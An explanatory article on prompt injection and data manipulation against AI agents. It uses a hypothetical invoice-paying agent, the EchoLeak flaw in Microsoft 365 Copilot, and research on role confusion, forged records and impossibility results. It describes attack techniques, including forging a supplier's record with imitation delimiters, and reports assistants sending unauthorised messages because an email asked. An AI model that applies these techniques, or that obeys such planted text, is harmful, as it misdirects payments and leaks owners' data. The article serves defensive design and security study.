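# Prompt injection and manipulation of what AI agents believe about their data

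## How an agent reads data, and why access is not the whole problem

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment service, reads the results, and repeats this until it has finished a task. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model behave in ways its developer or user did not intend. Agents are exposed to it because they spend much of their time reading what strangers have written, in emails, on web pages and in shared files. An attacker can therefore try to harm an agent's owner without breaking into anything, by writing text that the agent has permission to read. The agent may draw a false conclusion from that text, for instance about who sent a message or which bank account belongs to a supplier.

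### The loop

A hypothetical accounts agent at a mid-sized company has three tools. The first returns messages from the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices. The second gives the agent read-only access to supplier records, including the bank account on file for each supplier. The third makes payments. The agent enters a name, an amount and an account number, and the payment service carries out any payment up to 5,000 euros without human approval.

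Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The accounts agent would go through the same one:

1. A clerk types a request to pay this week's invoices. The agent's program, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model, combines the request with the developer's instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The text becomes a series of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word, and goes to the model.
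3. The model produces new tokens. They amount either to a final message for the clerk or to a tool call, in this case a call to read the mailbox.
4. The program, not the model, executes the call. It appends the result, say three emails with their senders, subjects and bodies, to the text it sent before.
5. The program sends the whole of this longer text to the model, which produces the next tool call, perhaps a look-up of the first supplier's record. The cycle repeats until the model writes to the clerk instead of calling a tool.

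The context is all the text that the model receives at one such step. Bolin points out that in Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI chose this for speed, since the model's servers can reuse earlier computation. An email that the accounts agent read at the start is therefore still there in full when the model picks an account number several steps later. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and when the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. This may not remove a malicious email, because, as Raghavan and Schneier (2025) warn in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a summary of a conversation can carry the injected text along with everything else.

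### One sequence of tokens

The parts of a context deserve very different degrees of trust, and developers label them. OpenAI's (2025) documentation of the Harmony format for its open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The model applies this order when instructions conflict. A designer could easily conclude that a supplier's email, which arrives as tool output, can never override the clerk's instructions.

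The same documentation shows why that conclusion is premature. Before anything reaches the model, software joins all the messages into one string, with special markers where each message begins and ends. In OpenAI's example, a question about the weather, the string contains, in order, the system text, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the temperature that the tool returned. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the platform where many developers get their models, says a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers are tokens too. Training makes a model likely to respect them, but no mechanism outside the model forces it to.

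Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed part of a database command into a web form and the database executed it. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database cannot execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, without distinguishing data from instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

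Not every injection works. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested an ordinary fake command hidden in a web page and found that it succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one of the models tried. Training clearly makes models tend to ignore such commands, but the paper's other experiments suggest why that tendency can fail. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. The training texts were identical across roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then placed text written in the style of a user's request inside markers for tool output. The probes would have classified this text as tool output if only the markers mattered, but in three of the models they gave "user" a probability of between 79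 and 88 percent.

The model's internal representation followed the wording more than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. The accounts agent may therefore give an email that sounds like the clerk some of the clerk's authority, even though the program has labelled the email correctly.

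### Where prompt injection comes from

The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, when Willison (2022) published *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, followed an instruction inside the text instead. Willison saw this as a security flaw. Companies were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and untrusted text into a single string, the same practice that had produced SQL injection. Willison hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, but seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

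In those first attacks, the attacker typed directly to the model. Within days, people were doing this for fun to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and the attacker never touches the application. Instead, the attacker puts text where the application will later retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email. To use David C's example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that a recruiter's scoring system would read as an order to approve the candidate. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Their catalogue of threats included theft, fraud and "manipulated content", in which the model gives its user a wrong summary of a document or hides a source.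 Falsified information was therefore on the list from the start, although in their account the attacker mostly brings it about by instructing the model.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan the internet for exposed machines, and confirmed about 15,000 indirect injections on the open web. Many were not criminal. Site owners had planted roughly 4,000 of them to protect their content from AI systems, and some 3,000 served to identify AI bots. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the injections rarely worked. Compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure.

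That is mildly reassuring about crude injections, but we can learn little from it about careful ones. To search so many pages, Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrasings, typically variants of an order to ignore previous instructions. Their search would have missed any text that contained a false statement but no instructions.

### Four ways to misdirect a payment

Suppose an attacker wants the 4,800 euros owed to a supplier called Hartmann Print. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, classify the data an agent reads as trusted if the tool or the agent itself generates it, and untrusted if an outsider can control it. An email contains both. The mail service fills in the sender's address, so that field is trusted, assuming the service works correctly. The subject line and body are untrusted, because the sender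 can write anything there. The attacker has at least four options.

They can steal the clerk's password, sign in as the clerk and tell the agent to pay their own account.

An attacker can send the supplier mailbox an email with a hidden instruction to pay the Hartmann invoice into a certain account. The instruction is addressed to whatever software processes the mail. If the model follows it, the model has treated data as a command. This is instruction injection, and most published defences target it.

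An attacker can also imitate the mailbox tool instead of giving the agent a command. The body of the email contains text laid out like the tool's own output, so the model reads one message as two. The second appears to come from Hartmann's real address and gives a new account number. This is agent data injection, in which an outsider's text passes for trusted data.

An attacker can also lie to the agent in a short, polite email from an address the company has never seen, claiming that Hartmann Print has changed banks and giving a new account for the open invoice. The email contains no instructions to the model and doesn't imitate any format. The agent reads both the sender's address and the body correctly, and still sends the payment to the new account.

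| Harm | What the attacker needs | What the agent gets wrong | Does anyone exceed their permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | The clerk's password | Who is at the keyboard | Yes, the attacker uses the clerk's account |
| Injected command | The mailbox address | Whose orders to follow | No |
| Forged sender record | The mailbox address and some knowledge of the tool's format | Who wrote the message | No |
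| False claim about bank details | The mailbox address | Whose bank account it is | No |

The last column shows why access control, the rules that set which user or program may take which action on which resource, covers only part of the problem. In each of the last three cases, every access check correctly passes. The supplier mailbox is meant to accept mail from anyone, and the agent is allowed to read it, look up Hartmann's record and pay 4,800 euros. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a general property of attacks on agents, in which a combination of authorised actions causes harm that no single action would have caused. A stronger password or a second login factor helps against the first attack but not the other three.

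In all four cases, the attacker directs how the agent uses its power to make payments but never holds that power. They have no account, session or credential that the company could revoke, and an administrator would find no broken rule. A security engineer might still say that the attacker gains access, since they end up directing payments without permission. This is partly right (the old term is a confused deputy), and it explains why the 5,000-euro ceiling is worth having even when the attacker only lies to the agent.

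Whether the plain lie counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. David C describes the indirect form as text that ends up "treated as an instruction", which would exclude the lie. The broader definition, any text that makes the model behave as nobody intended, includes it. Under either definition, the lie is harder to prevent than the other two attacks. If a model never confused instructions with data, the injected command would fail, but the forged sender record and the false claim would still work. If it also never confused trusted data with untrusted data, the forgery would fail too. The lie could still work, because the agent had already correctly classified the email as an outsider's word and still had to decide whether it was true. Raghavan and Schneier make the same point about AI in general when they write that a system can interpret its inputs accurately and still "be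 fully corrupt". A human clerk can fall for the same email, but may also find it odd that Hartmann is writing from a new address and phone to check.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of an outsider turning an authorised assistant against its owner is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats, and only employees can query it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack that required the attacker only to send one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that caused the employee's own software to send them to the attacker's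 server, without the employee clicking on anything.

Copilot had permission to read everything it read, and the attacker had none. Ravia (2025), who leads the research group that discovered the vulnerability, writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, to the group's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The group has an interest in making this claim because it also develops software to protect such systems, but Reddy and Gujral, who work at a university, also describe an attacker with no insider access.

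Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public entry, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The paper describes the attack as a controlled research demonstration, with no known use against customers.

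EchoLeak is another example of an injected command, but this one made the assistant disclose data rather than make a payment. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection in its copy of the vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The attack also relied on some conventional gaps in how Microsoft filtered Copilot's output. It is good evidence that an assistant can leak data while staying within its permissions, but it doesn't show how often a false claim with no command attached would succeed.

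### What "belief" means for an agent

Philosophers have not settled whether language models have beliefs, though it is natural to say that the agent believed something false in the forgery and the lie. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions that a model's internal state would have to meet to count as a belief, and leaves open whether any model has such states. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the term "quasi-beliefs".

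For security work, it is enough to say that an agent believes whatever it treats as true in its answers and actions. The accounts agent believes that an account belongs to Hartmann Print if it pays Hartmann's invoice into that account, or if it gives the clerk that account number when asked for Hartmann's. This definition implies nothing about inner experience or humanlike conviction. It is useful because a tester can apply it without any theory of what happens inside the model. The tester puts the polite email in the mailbox, runs the agent, and checks the account number in the payment call.

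## Stating what the agent must get right

A tester who checks the account number in a payment call has to know which number is correct and why. The designer should settle this before choosing any defence. This means listing the actions that could cause harm, writing down what the agent must believe correctly before taking each one, and deciding what evidence each belief may rest on.

### From actions to beliefs

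For the accounts agent, the list is short:

| Action | Belief it depends on | What the belief may rest on | What it may not rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | This supplier sent it | The sender's address, as the mail service recorded it | A name, signature or quoted message in the body |
| Pay an invoice | The company owes the money | A matching order, and no earlier payment of the same invoice | The invoice's own statement that payment is due |
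| Pay an invoice | The account belongs to the supplier | The account in the supplier record | An account number in an email or attachment |
| Tell the clerk that a supplier has changed banks | The supplier really has changed banks | A call to the phone number already on file | The email that announces the change |

The last row covers an answer rather than a payment because a clerk who trusts the answer may update the supplier record, which would redirect every later payment. The second row shows a gap in the design. The agent can read the mailbox and look up bank accounts, but it can't see what the company ordered, so its only evidence that the money is owed is the invoice itself. The designer has to give it access to the orders or ask the clerk to confirm each invoice.

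Safety engineers use a fuller version of this procedure, Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *RL-STPA* (2026) describes its five steps: define the losses to prevent, map who controls what, identify unsafe actions, work out why they might occur, and derive requirements that rule them out. For the accounts agent, one loss is sending 4,800 euros to a stranger, and the unsafe action is a payment call with the wrong account number. STPA suits this problem because it also covers accidents that don't start with a broken component. When the agent believes a lie about Hartmann Print's bank, the mailbox, the model and the payment service may all be working as designed.

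*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find an agent's safety requirements and information-flow control to enforce them. Information-flow control labels data by source or secrecy, carries the labels through each computation, and checks them before the agent acts.

The table sets requirements for each belief because an action can serve the user's task and still contain a value that an outsider chose. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a cooking assistant that a user has told to order ingredients. The recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. The user wanted the ingredients, but only the user should choose the card. Siu and colleagues count this as a breach of "source authorization", one of four properties in their definition of a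 secure action.

Their formula is more lenient than their example. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, but it already requires every action to serve the task, so the condition on sources excludes nothing more. The card order would pass unless the separate rules on data flow stopped the recipe page's text from reaching the payment tool. The accounts agent has the same weakness, since paying Hartmann's invoice serves the clerk's request whichever account receives the money.

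Putting such requirements in the agent's instructions already helps. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an internal task its user had authorised and to send an outside contact a message the user had not approved. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

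### Observe, orient, decide, act

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier offer a way to find where an agent's belief might go wrong. US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeating loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means fitting observations into a picture of the situation. An agent runs the same loop, but physics limited what a pilot's radar could show, and no similar limit applies to what someone can write in an email that the agent reads.

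The risks differ by stage. While the agent observes, an attacker can feed it injected text or false sensor readings. The agent's orientation depends on its training as well as its context, so an attacker who poisoned the training data months earlier may have planted a behaviour that a certain phrase will trigger. When the agent decides, it may prefer a malicious source because someone tampered with the model through fine-tuning or because the model learned the wrong objective. When the agent acts, it may confuse one tool with another, or an attacker may alter its output. Each tool call also relies on the earlier stages having gone well, since the payment service does not check why the agent thinks an account is Hartmann's.

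Raghavan and Schneier conclude that agents need "semantic integrity", which means verifying the interpretation and context of data as well as the data itself. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an email on its way to the company, but not that the account number in it is Hartmann's or that the agent understood the email. Raghavan and Schneier offer no method for verifying these things, and ask how anyone could "checksum a thought". Semantic integrity is therefore a goal, and it is a broad one because it covers both whether the agent read the email properly and whether the email is true.

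They also claim that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure one checks everything slowly because, in their view, AI cannot be trusted to do the checking. A fast and secure one is deliberately limited in what it can do. In a follow-up essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) would choose fast and secure for a drive-through restaurant, with an AI that understands only food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

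Neither essay derives the three-way trade-off from anything more basic, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. It also seems to apply to individual beliefs rather than whole agents. For example, comparing an invoice's account number with the supplier record takes milliseconds and requires no intelligence. A change of account is harder to verify, but such changes are rare enough that the company can check them slowly. The accounts agent could therefore process most payments quickly and take longer only when an account changes.

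### Four integrity properties

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, come closer to a specification. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, and for CompCert, a compiler for the C language, there is a mathematical proof of this. An agent translates a user's request into tool calls, and Qu and colleagues want a comparable standard for that translation. They trace the threats to two sources, the untrusted data that an agent reads and the untrusted tools that it runs, and derive four properties:

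- Instruction integrity requires every action to stem from an authenticated user's instruction. The user may delegate, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe's steps then count as authorised within that scope. An agent that forwards files because an email told it to violates this property.
- Data-flow integrity requires the values in tool calls to respect rules about where data comes from and where it may go. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a report on a software fault, and an injected line in a log file causes the agent to include passwords and similar settings in the report it emails to a colleague.
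- Judgment integrity requires the agent's decisions to follow from the user's objectives, without adversarial text in the data distorting them.
- Tool integrity requires each tool or plug-in to do what it declares and nothing else. An image generator that secretly copies the user's login keys violates it. This is a practical concern for OpenClaw, an agent framework with community-written add-ons, where a campaign called ClawHavoc planted more than 1,000 malicious ones.

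Qu and colleagues argue that these properties are jointly sufficient because they protect every step at which an attacker could interfere. At each step, an agent either reasons about data, constructs an action or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. Construction can fail if the agent chooses a tool call that the user did not intend, which instruction integrity rules out, or fills in the call with data that should not be there, which data-flow integrity rules out. Tool integrity protects execution.

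The argument works only if each property's definition covers the whole failure it is supposed to exclude. Instruction integrity clearly covers the injected command to pay Hartmann's invoice into another account. A forged sender record contains no command, so it would have to fall under judgment integrity or a data-flow rule. The plain lie about a new bank account is harder to classify because of how judgment integrity is defined.

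### The formula for judgment integrity

Qu and colleagues define the property with an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's query and d is the untrusted data that the agent must read to answer it. J(q, d) is the agent's decision, such as a review score, a ranking or the choice of an account to pay. The text an attacker adds is δ (delta), and ⊕ means adding it to d. The equation must hold for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that a "correct reasoner" would still reach the same "ground-truth answer" with δ in place.

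The equation requires stable decisions but not accurate ones, so a reviewing agent could satisfy it by giving every paper six out of ten. A tester also has to measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each decision occurs.

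*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) builds this randomness into a similar definition. Its "semantic-faithful control" requires that whenever two inputs have the same meaning, a model has the same probabilities of refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. The definition covers changes of encoding, such as look-alike characters or a meaningless string at the end. Qu and colleagues' δ can also be a meaningful sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

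In one test case, someone adds a sentence to a paper under review, claiming that leading experts widely regard the paper as the best work in its field. The experiments and proofs are unchanged, so a correct reviewer would give the same score, and the agent must too. Expert opinion may be some evidence of quality, but the sentence is only the paper's own report of that opinion, and the user asked for an assessment of the work. The equation is clear in this case, and a tester can check whether it holds by running the agent with and without the sentence.

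It is harder to say whether a false bank detail is an irrelevant addition. Suppose an attacker takes over Hartmann Print's real mailbox, replies in an existing thread, quotes the right invoice number and gives a new account. The paying company normally accepts account changes from that address, so any careful reader with only its mailbox and the supplier record would accept this one.

If "correct" means correct given the data, the injected text is relevant, because a careful reader would change their answer because of it. The equation then does not restrict the agent, which can pay the thief without violating judgment integrity.

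If "correct" means true in the world, the agent must ignore the new account number in the email, because Hartmann's account has not changed. But if Hartmann had really changed banks and sent the same email, word for word, from the same address, the agent would have to use the new number. J receives identical inputs in the two cases, so it cannot reliably return different accounts. Neither an agent nor a human clerk could meet this version of the standard from the mailbox and the record alone.

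Qu and colleagues' definition mentions both a "ground-truth answer" and a "correct reasoner", and in the paper-review example the two agree. In the bank example they come apart, and a designer needs two separate requirements. The agent must read honestly, giving the data the weight that a careful reader would give it. The data must also be true, at least where a consequential action depends on it. A tester can examine honest reading by adding irrelevant text and watching the decision. No test of the model can establish that Hartmann's account number is right, because that depends on who supplied the number and how the company checked it. (An attacker who plants the criteria for a decision, rather than evidence, makes the boundary of "irrelevant" harder still to draw.)

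This also limits the claim that the four properties are sufficient. Under the first reading, judgment integrity does not stop the lie. Data-flow integrity could still stop it, but only if someone has written the rule in the third row of the table, which requires payment accounts to come from the supplier record. That rule would also delay a genuine account change until somebody updated the record, and the company would then depend on how carefully that person checked the change.

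### The case that injection cannot be solved

Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection is still first on the list of dangers to language-model applications published by OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks. Some researchers doubt it will ever leave the list.

Raghavan and Schneier argue that each proposed remedy inside a model gives attackers something new to exploit. If developers mark data with delimiters, attackers include delimiters in their text. If some instructions take priority, attackers claim that priority for their own. If a second model checks the first, attackers can target the second model too. In 2025 Raghavan and Schneier wrote that injection "might be unsolvable" in present models, and in a 2026 essay they called it unsolvable. They also concede in that essay that they do not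 know whether a model could be immune while receiving commands and untrusted text through the same channel, so their position is an informed judgment rather than a proof.

Pant and colleagues do offer a proof. A language model first converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the token for "pay" becomes the same vector whether the clerk or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

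½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It runs from 0, when they are distributed identically, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the observer would be wrong 1 percent of the time. The error disappears only if there is no overlap.

In the first layer, the overlap follows from the shared vectors. Pant and colleagues assume it for later layers, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings. That assumption is plausible because Ye and colleagues' probes often misclassified tool output as a user's words. But the formula doesn't give an attack's success rate, and a very small error rate might be tolerable for a payment of 50 euros.

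*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related result for wrappers, programs that process a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper leaves harmless prompts usable and a tiny change in its input never causes a sudden jump in its output, then under some further mathematical conditions the wrapper must let some unsafe prompts through.

Both proofs concern what happens inside the model or in a filter directly in front of it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent may correctly treat this statement as data and still not know whether it is true. If the agent ignores all such statements, it will also refuse refunds that the department head did approve.

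Their theorem generalises the problem of the two identical Hartmann emails. An agent observes some verified evidence and some claims that it cannot verify. Two states of the world can produce exactly the same observation, one in which paying the new account is appropriate and one in which an attacker wrote the email. The agent cannot tell the two states apart, so it pays with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, an agent that pays nine times out of ten blocks only one in ten legitimate payments, but it also carries out nine in ten of these attacks.

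The proof is sound, but it does not justify the word "always" in the paper's title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. They also say that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They expect the problem to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is a forecast about how people will use agents. The theorem also counts a blocked payment and a stolen one as equal errors. For the company, blocking a genuine change of account means a phone call and perhaps a day's delay, while accepting a false one costs 4,800 euros. The company can sensibly set p to zero and let the clerk make the phone call.

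Their most striking experiment is strong evidence that current models can misread who said what, but it does not establish impossibility. An attacking model had up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs to write an email that would make an assistant send a message its user had not authorised. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email, which the assistant then treated as the user's own instruction. This mistake was avoidable, because a careful reader would have noticed that an outsider had supplied the quotation. A search of the user's sent mail could also have shown whether the message was real, though the assistant apparently had no tool for this.

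OpenAI has also stopped promising a complete solution, even though it sells agents and would benefit from promising one. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that detecting a well-developed attack with a filter amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

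### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Raghavan and Schneier hold that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A commenter on the online version of their essay, A Nonny Bunny, objected that this would rule out any system built on human beings, yet people can rely fairly well on shops and hospitals. The objection is a good one, because companies already assume that some employees will believe some lies and organise their work accordingly.

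OpenAI draws the same comparison with customer-support staff who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes mislead them, so their employer's software limits how much they can refund and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would face, to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose the accounts agent accepts one false bank detail in ten, and a second check also misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, only one false detail in a hundred passes both. But if the second check is another copy of the model reading the same email, whatever fooled the first copy may well fool the second, and the rate could stay near one in ten. Calling the number on file is better, because an attacker who controls Hartmann's mailbox probably does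 not control Hartmann's phone line.

Software outside the model can do more than make successful attacks less likely. Pant and colleagues' impossibility result excludes systems in which an external program decides whether a tool call may go ahead, and *The Defense Trilemma* similarly excludes systems that may reject or redirect an input. Pant and colleagues compare injection to buffer overflows, attacks that make a computer run data as code. Containing those attacks took roughly three decades of layered measures in hardware, operating systems and programming languages.

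An external program can guarantee some properties more strongly than others. According to Qu and colleagues, designers can strongly enforce instruction integrity by planning every tool call from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, as a system called CaMeL does. This makes the agent less useful, since some plans have to depend on what the agent reads. Designers can enforce data-flow integrity with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted email recipients, but somebody has to write them for each tool. Code inspection and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, only partly secure tool integrity, because a malicious tool can still misuse whatever access it has.

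Judgment integrity has no such guarantee. An agent that reviews papers or compares products must let untrusted text influence its decision, because that text is the evidence. Qu and colleagues found no defence that could guarantee the agent would ignore every irrelevant addition. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should constrain it with safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and consider not using one if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

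The payment service can refuse to pay any account that is not in the supplier record, whatever the accounts agent has come to believe about Hartmann's bank. This rule cannot determine whether Hartmann delivered the printing it invoiced for, so the agent still has to judge that correctly.

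## Finding forged records and forged metadata

The accounts agent may treat an invoice as coming from Hartmann Print only if the mail service recorded Hartmann's address as the sender. To follow this rule, the model must distinguish what the mail service recorded from what the sender typed, but both reach it as text in the same tool result. Before choosing a defence, a designer should find every place where the agent relies on this distinction.

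### Marking the fields

The inspection should start from real output. The designer runs each tool, prints the result exactly as the model receives it, and writes next to each field who determines its value. By Choi and colleagues' definition, an outsider's text remains untrusted when a tool passes it on with little change. The designer then writes down which decisions rest on each field. For the accounts agent, the list might look like this:

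| Tool result | Field | Who determines it | What the agent decides from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Message number | The mail service | Which message to open |
| Email | Sender's address | The mail service | Whether the supplier sent the invoice |
| Email | Display name, subject, body, attachment names | The sender | The amount and invoice number, after a check against the order |
| Supplier record | Supplier number, bank account | The company's staff | Where the money goes |
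| Supplier record | Notes | The company's staff, who may paste in suppliers' text | Nothing, ideally |
| Payment confirmation | Status and date | The payment service | Whether the company has already paid |
| Payment confirmation | Payee's name | The supplier, if the agent copied it from the invoice | Nothing, ideally |
| Any | Which tool ran, and with what input | The agent's program | Whether a check has taken place |

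A field with an official-sounding name is easy to mark wrongly. Anyone can set the display name on an email, so "Hartmann Print" in front of an unfamiliar address doesn't prove that Hartmann Print sent the message. If the agent copies a payee's name from an invoice, the payment service's confirmation includes that name, which then looks like the service's own data.

Web page titles are similar. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, that began with a page title written to look like a damaged log from an automated software build, followed by a recovery procedure. The attacker aimed to extract data from the user's machine. A designer who had marked "title" as the browser's own information would have missed this attack.

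The system sets some facts that no single field contains. The mail service determines the number of messages and where each one ends, and the agent relies on this whenever it counts invoices or adds up amounts. The table also needs a row for these boundaries, because an attacker who can make the model detect a false boundary can invent a whole record.

### The same text, misread in two ways

Choi and colleagues use two formulas to distinguish agent data injection from instruction injection. They write a call to the model as LLM(I, D), where I is the instructions and D is the agent's data. The data has a trusted part, D_T, and an untrusted part, D_U. D_U ∥ D_A is untrusted data in which the attacker has embedded the text D_A.

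For instruction injection:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

For agent data injection:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

The sign ≈ means the two sides produce almost the same output. The left sides are identical because in both cases the attacker puts text where outsiders may write. In instruction injection, the model responds much as if the clerk or the developer had written that text. In agent data injection, it responds much as if the mail service or another tool had generated it.

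Choi and colleagues do not specify how similar the outputs must be, so the formulas can classify attacks but cannot measure them. The formulas also suggest a simple check. A tester can put Hartmann's address in the real sender field of a test message and run the agent, then move the address into a forged record in the body and run it again. If the agent treats both messages as Hartmann's, it is not keeping the sender field separate from the body.

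The model correctly leaves the polite lie about Hartmann's new bank in D_U, as a stranger's claim, but still accepts it as true, so this case fits neither formula.

A successful instruction injection makes the agent do something the clerk never asked for, whereas agent data injection makes it do the clerk's task using false information. Someone who checked only whether the agent's actions matched the request would miss the data injection.

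### Why correct escaping does not help

Tools often return records in JSON, a text format that puts field names and text values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. These characters are delimiters, which mark where one field or record stops and the next begins. Attackers have put delimiters into web forms for decades, and the standard defense is called escaping. The software puts a backslash before any quotation mark in an outsider's text, so that a parser, a program that reads JSON by fixed rules, treats the mark as an ordinary character. The parser therefore reads an email as one record, no matter how closely the email's body resembles a new one.

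A language model infers the structure of a passage from all of its tokens, using what it has learned from examples of records, instead of applying those rules. The backslash is only one clue, and everything around it may suggest a new record. Choi and colleagues call the technique "probabilistic delimiter injection" because the model will probably treat the attacker's characters as boundaries, even though the tool treats them as plain text. Ye and colleagues' probes showed a related weakness, in which the style of a passage outweighed the markers around it.

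Suppose a stranger writes to the supplier mailbox. The mail tool returns one record, shown here in outline, with the author of each part in brackets:

```
MESSAGE 1
  sender:   an unfamiliar address            (mail service)
  subject:  Question about an invoice        (stranger)
  body:     Good morning ...                 (stranger)
            imitation of the end of a record (stranger)
            imitation of a new record:       (stranger)
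              sender:  Hartmann's real address
              body:    our new account is ...
```

The model may read it as two:

```
MESSAGE 1
  sender:   an unfamiliar address
  subject:  Question about an invoice
  body:     Good morning ...

MESSAGE 2
  sender:   Hartmann's real address
  body:     our new account is ...
```

The mail service never recorded Hartmann's address, but the address appears in the model's input where the mail service's entry would normally be. The agent can therefore follow its rule about senders exactly and still be wrong.

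A forgery can work even when it imitates the real format poorly. Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of punctuation on GPT-5.2. Escaped double quotation marks, which are what an attacker's text contains after proper escaping, succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Curly quotation marks succeeded 43.3 percent of the time and dollar signs 38.8 percent, although no JSON parser would accept a dollar sign as a quotation mark. Escaped quotation marks with parentheses in place of braces succeeded 35.8 percent of the time.

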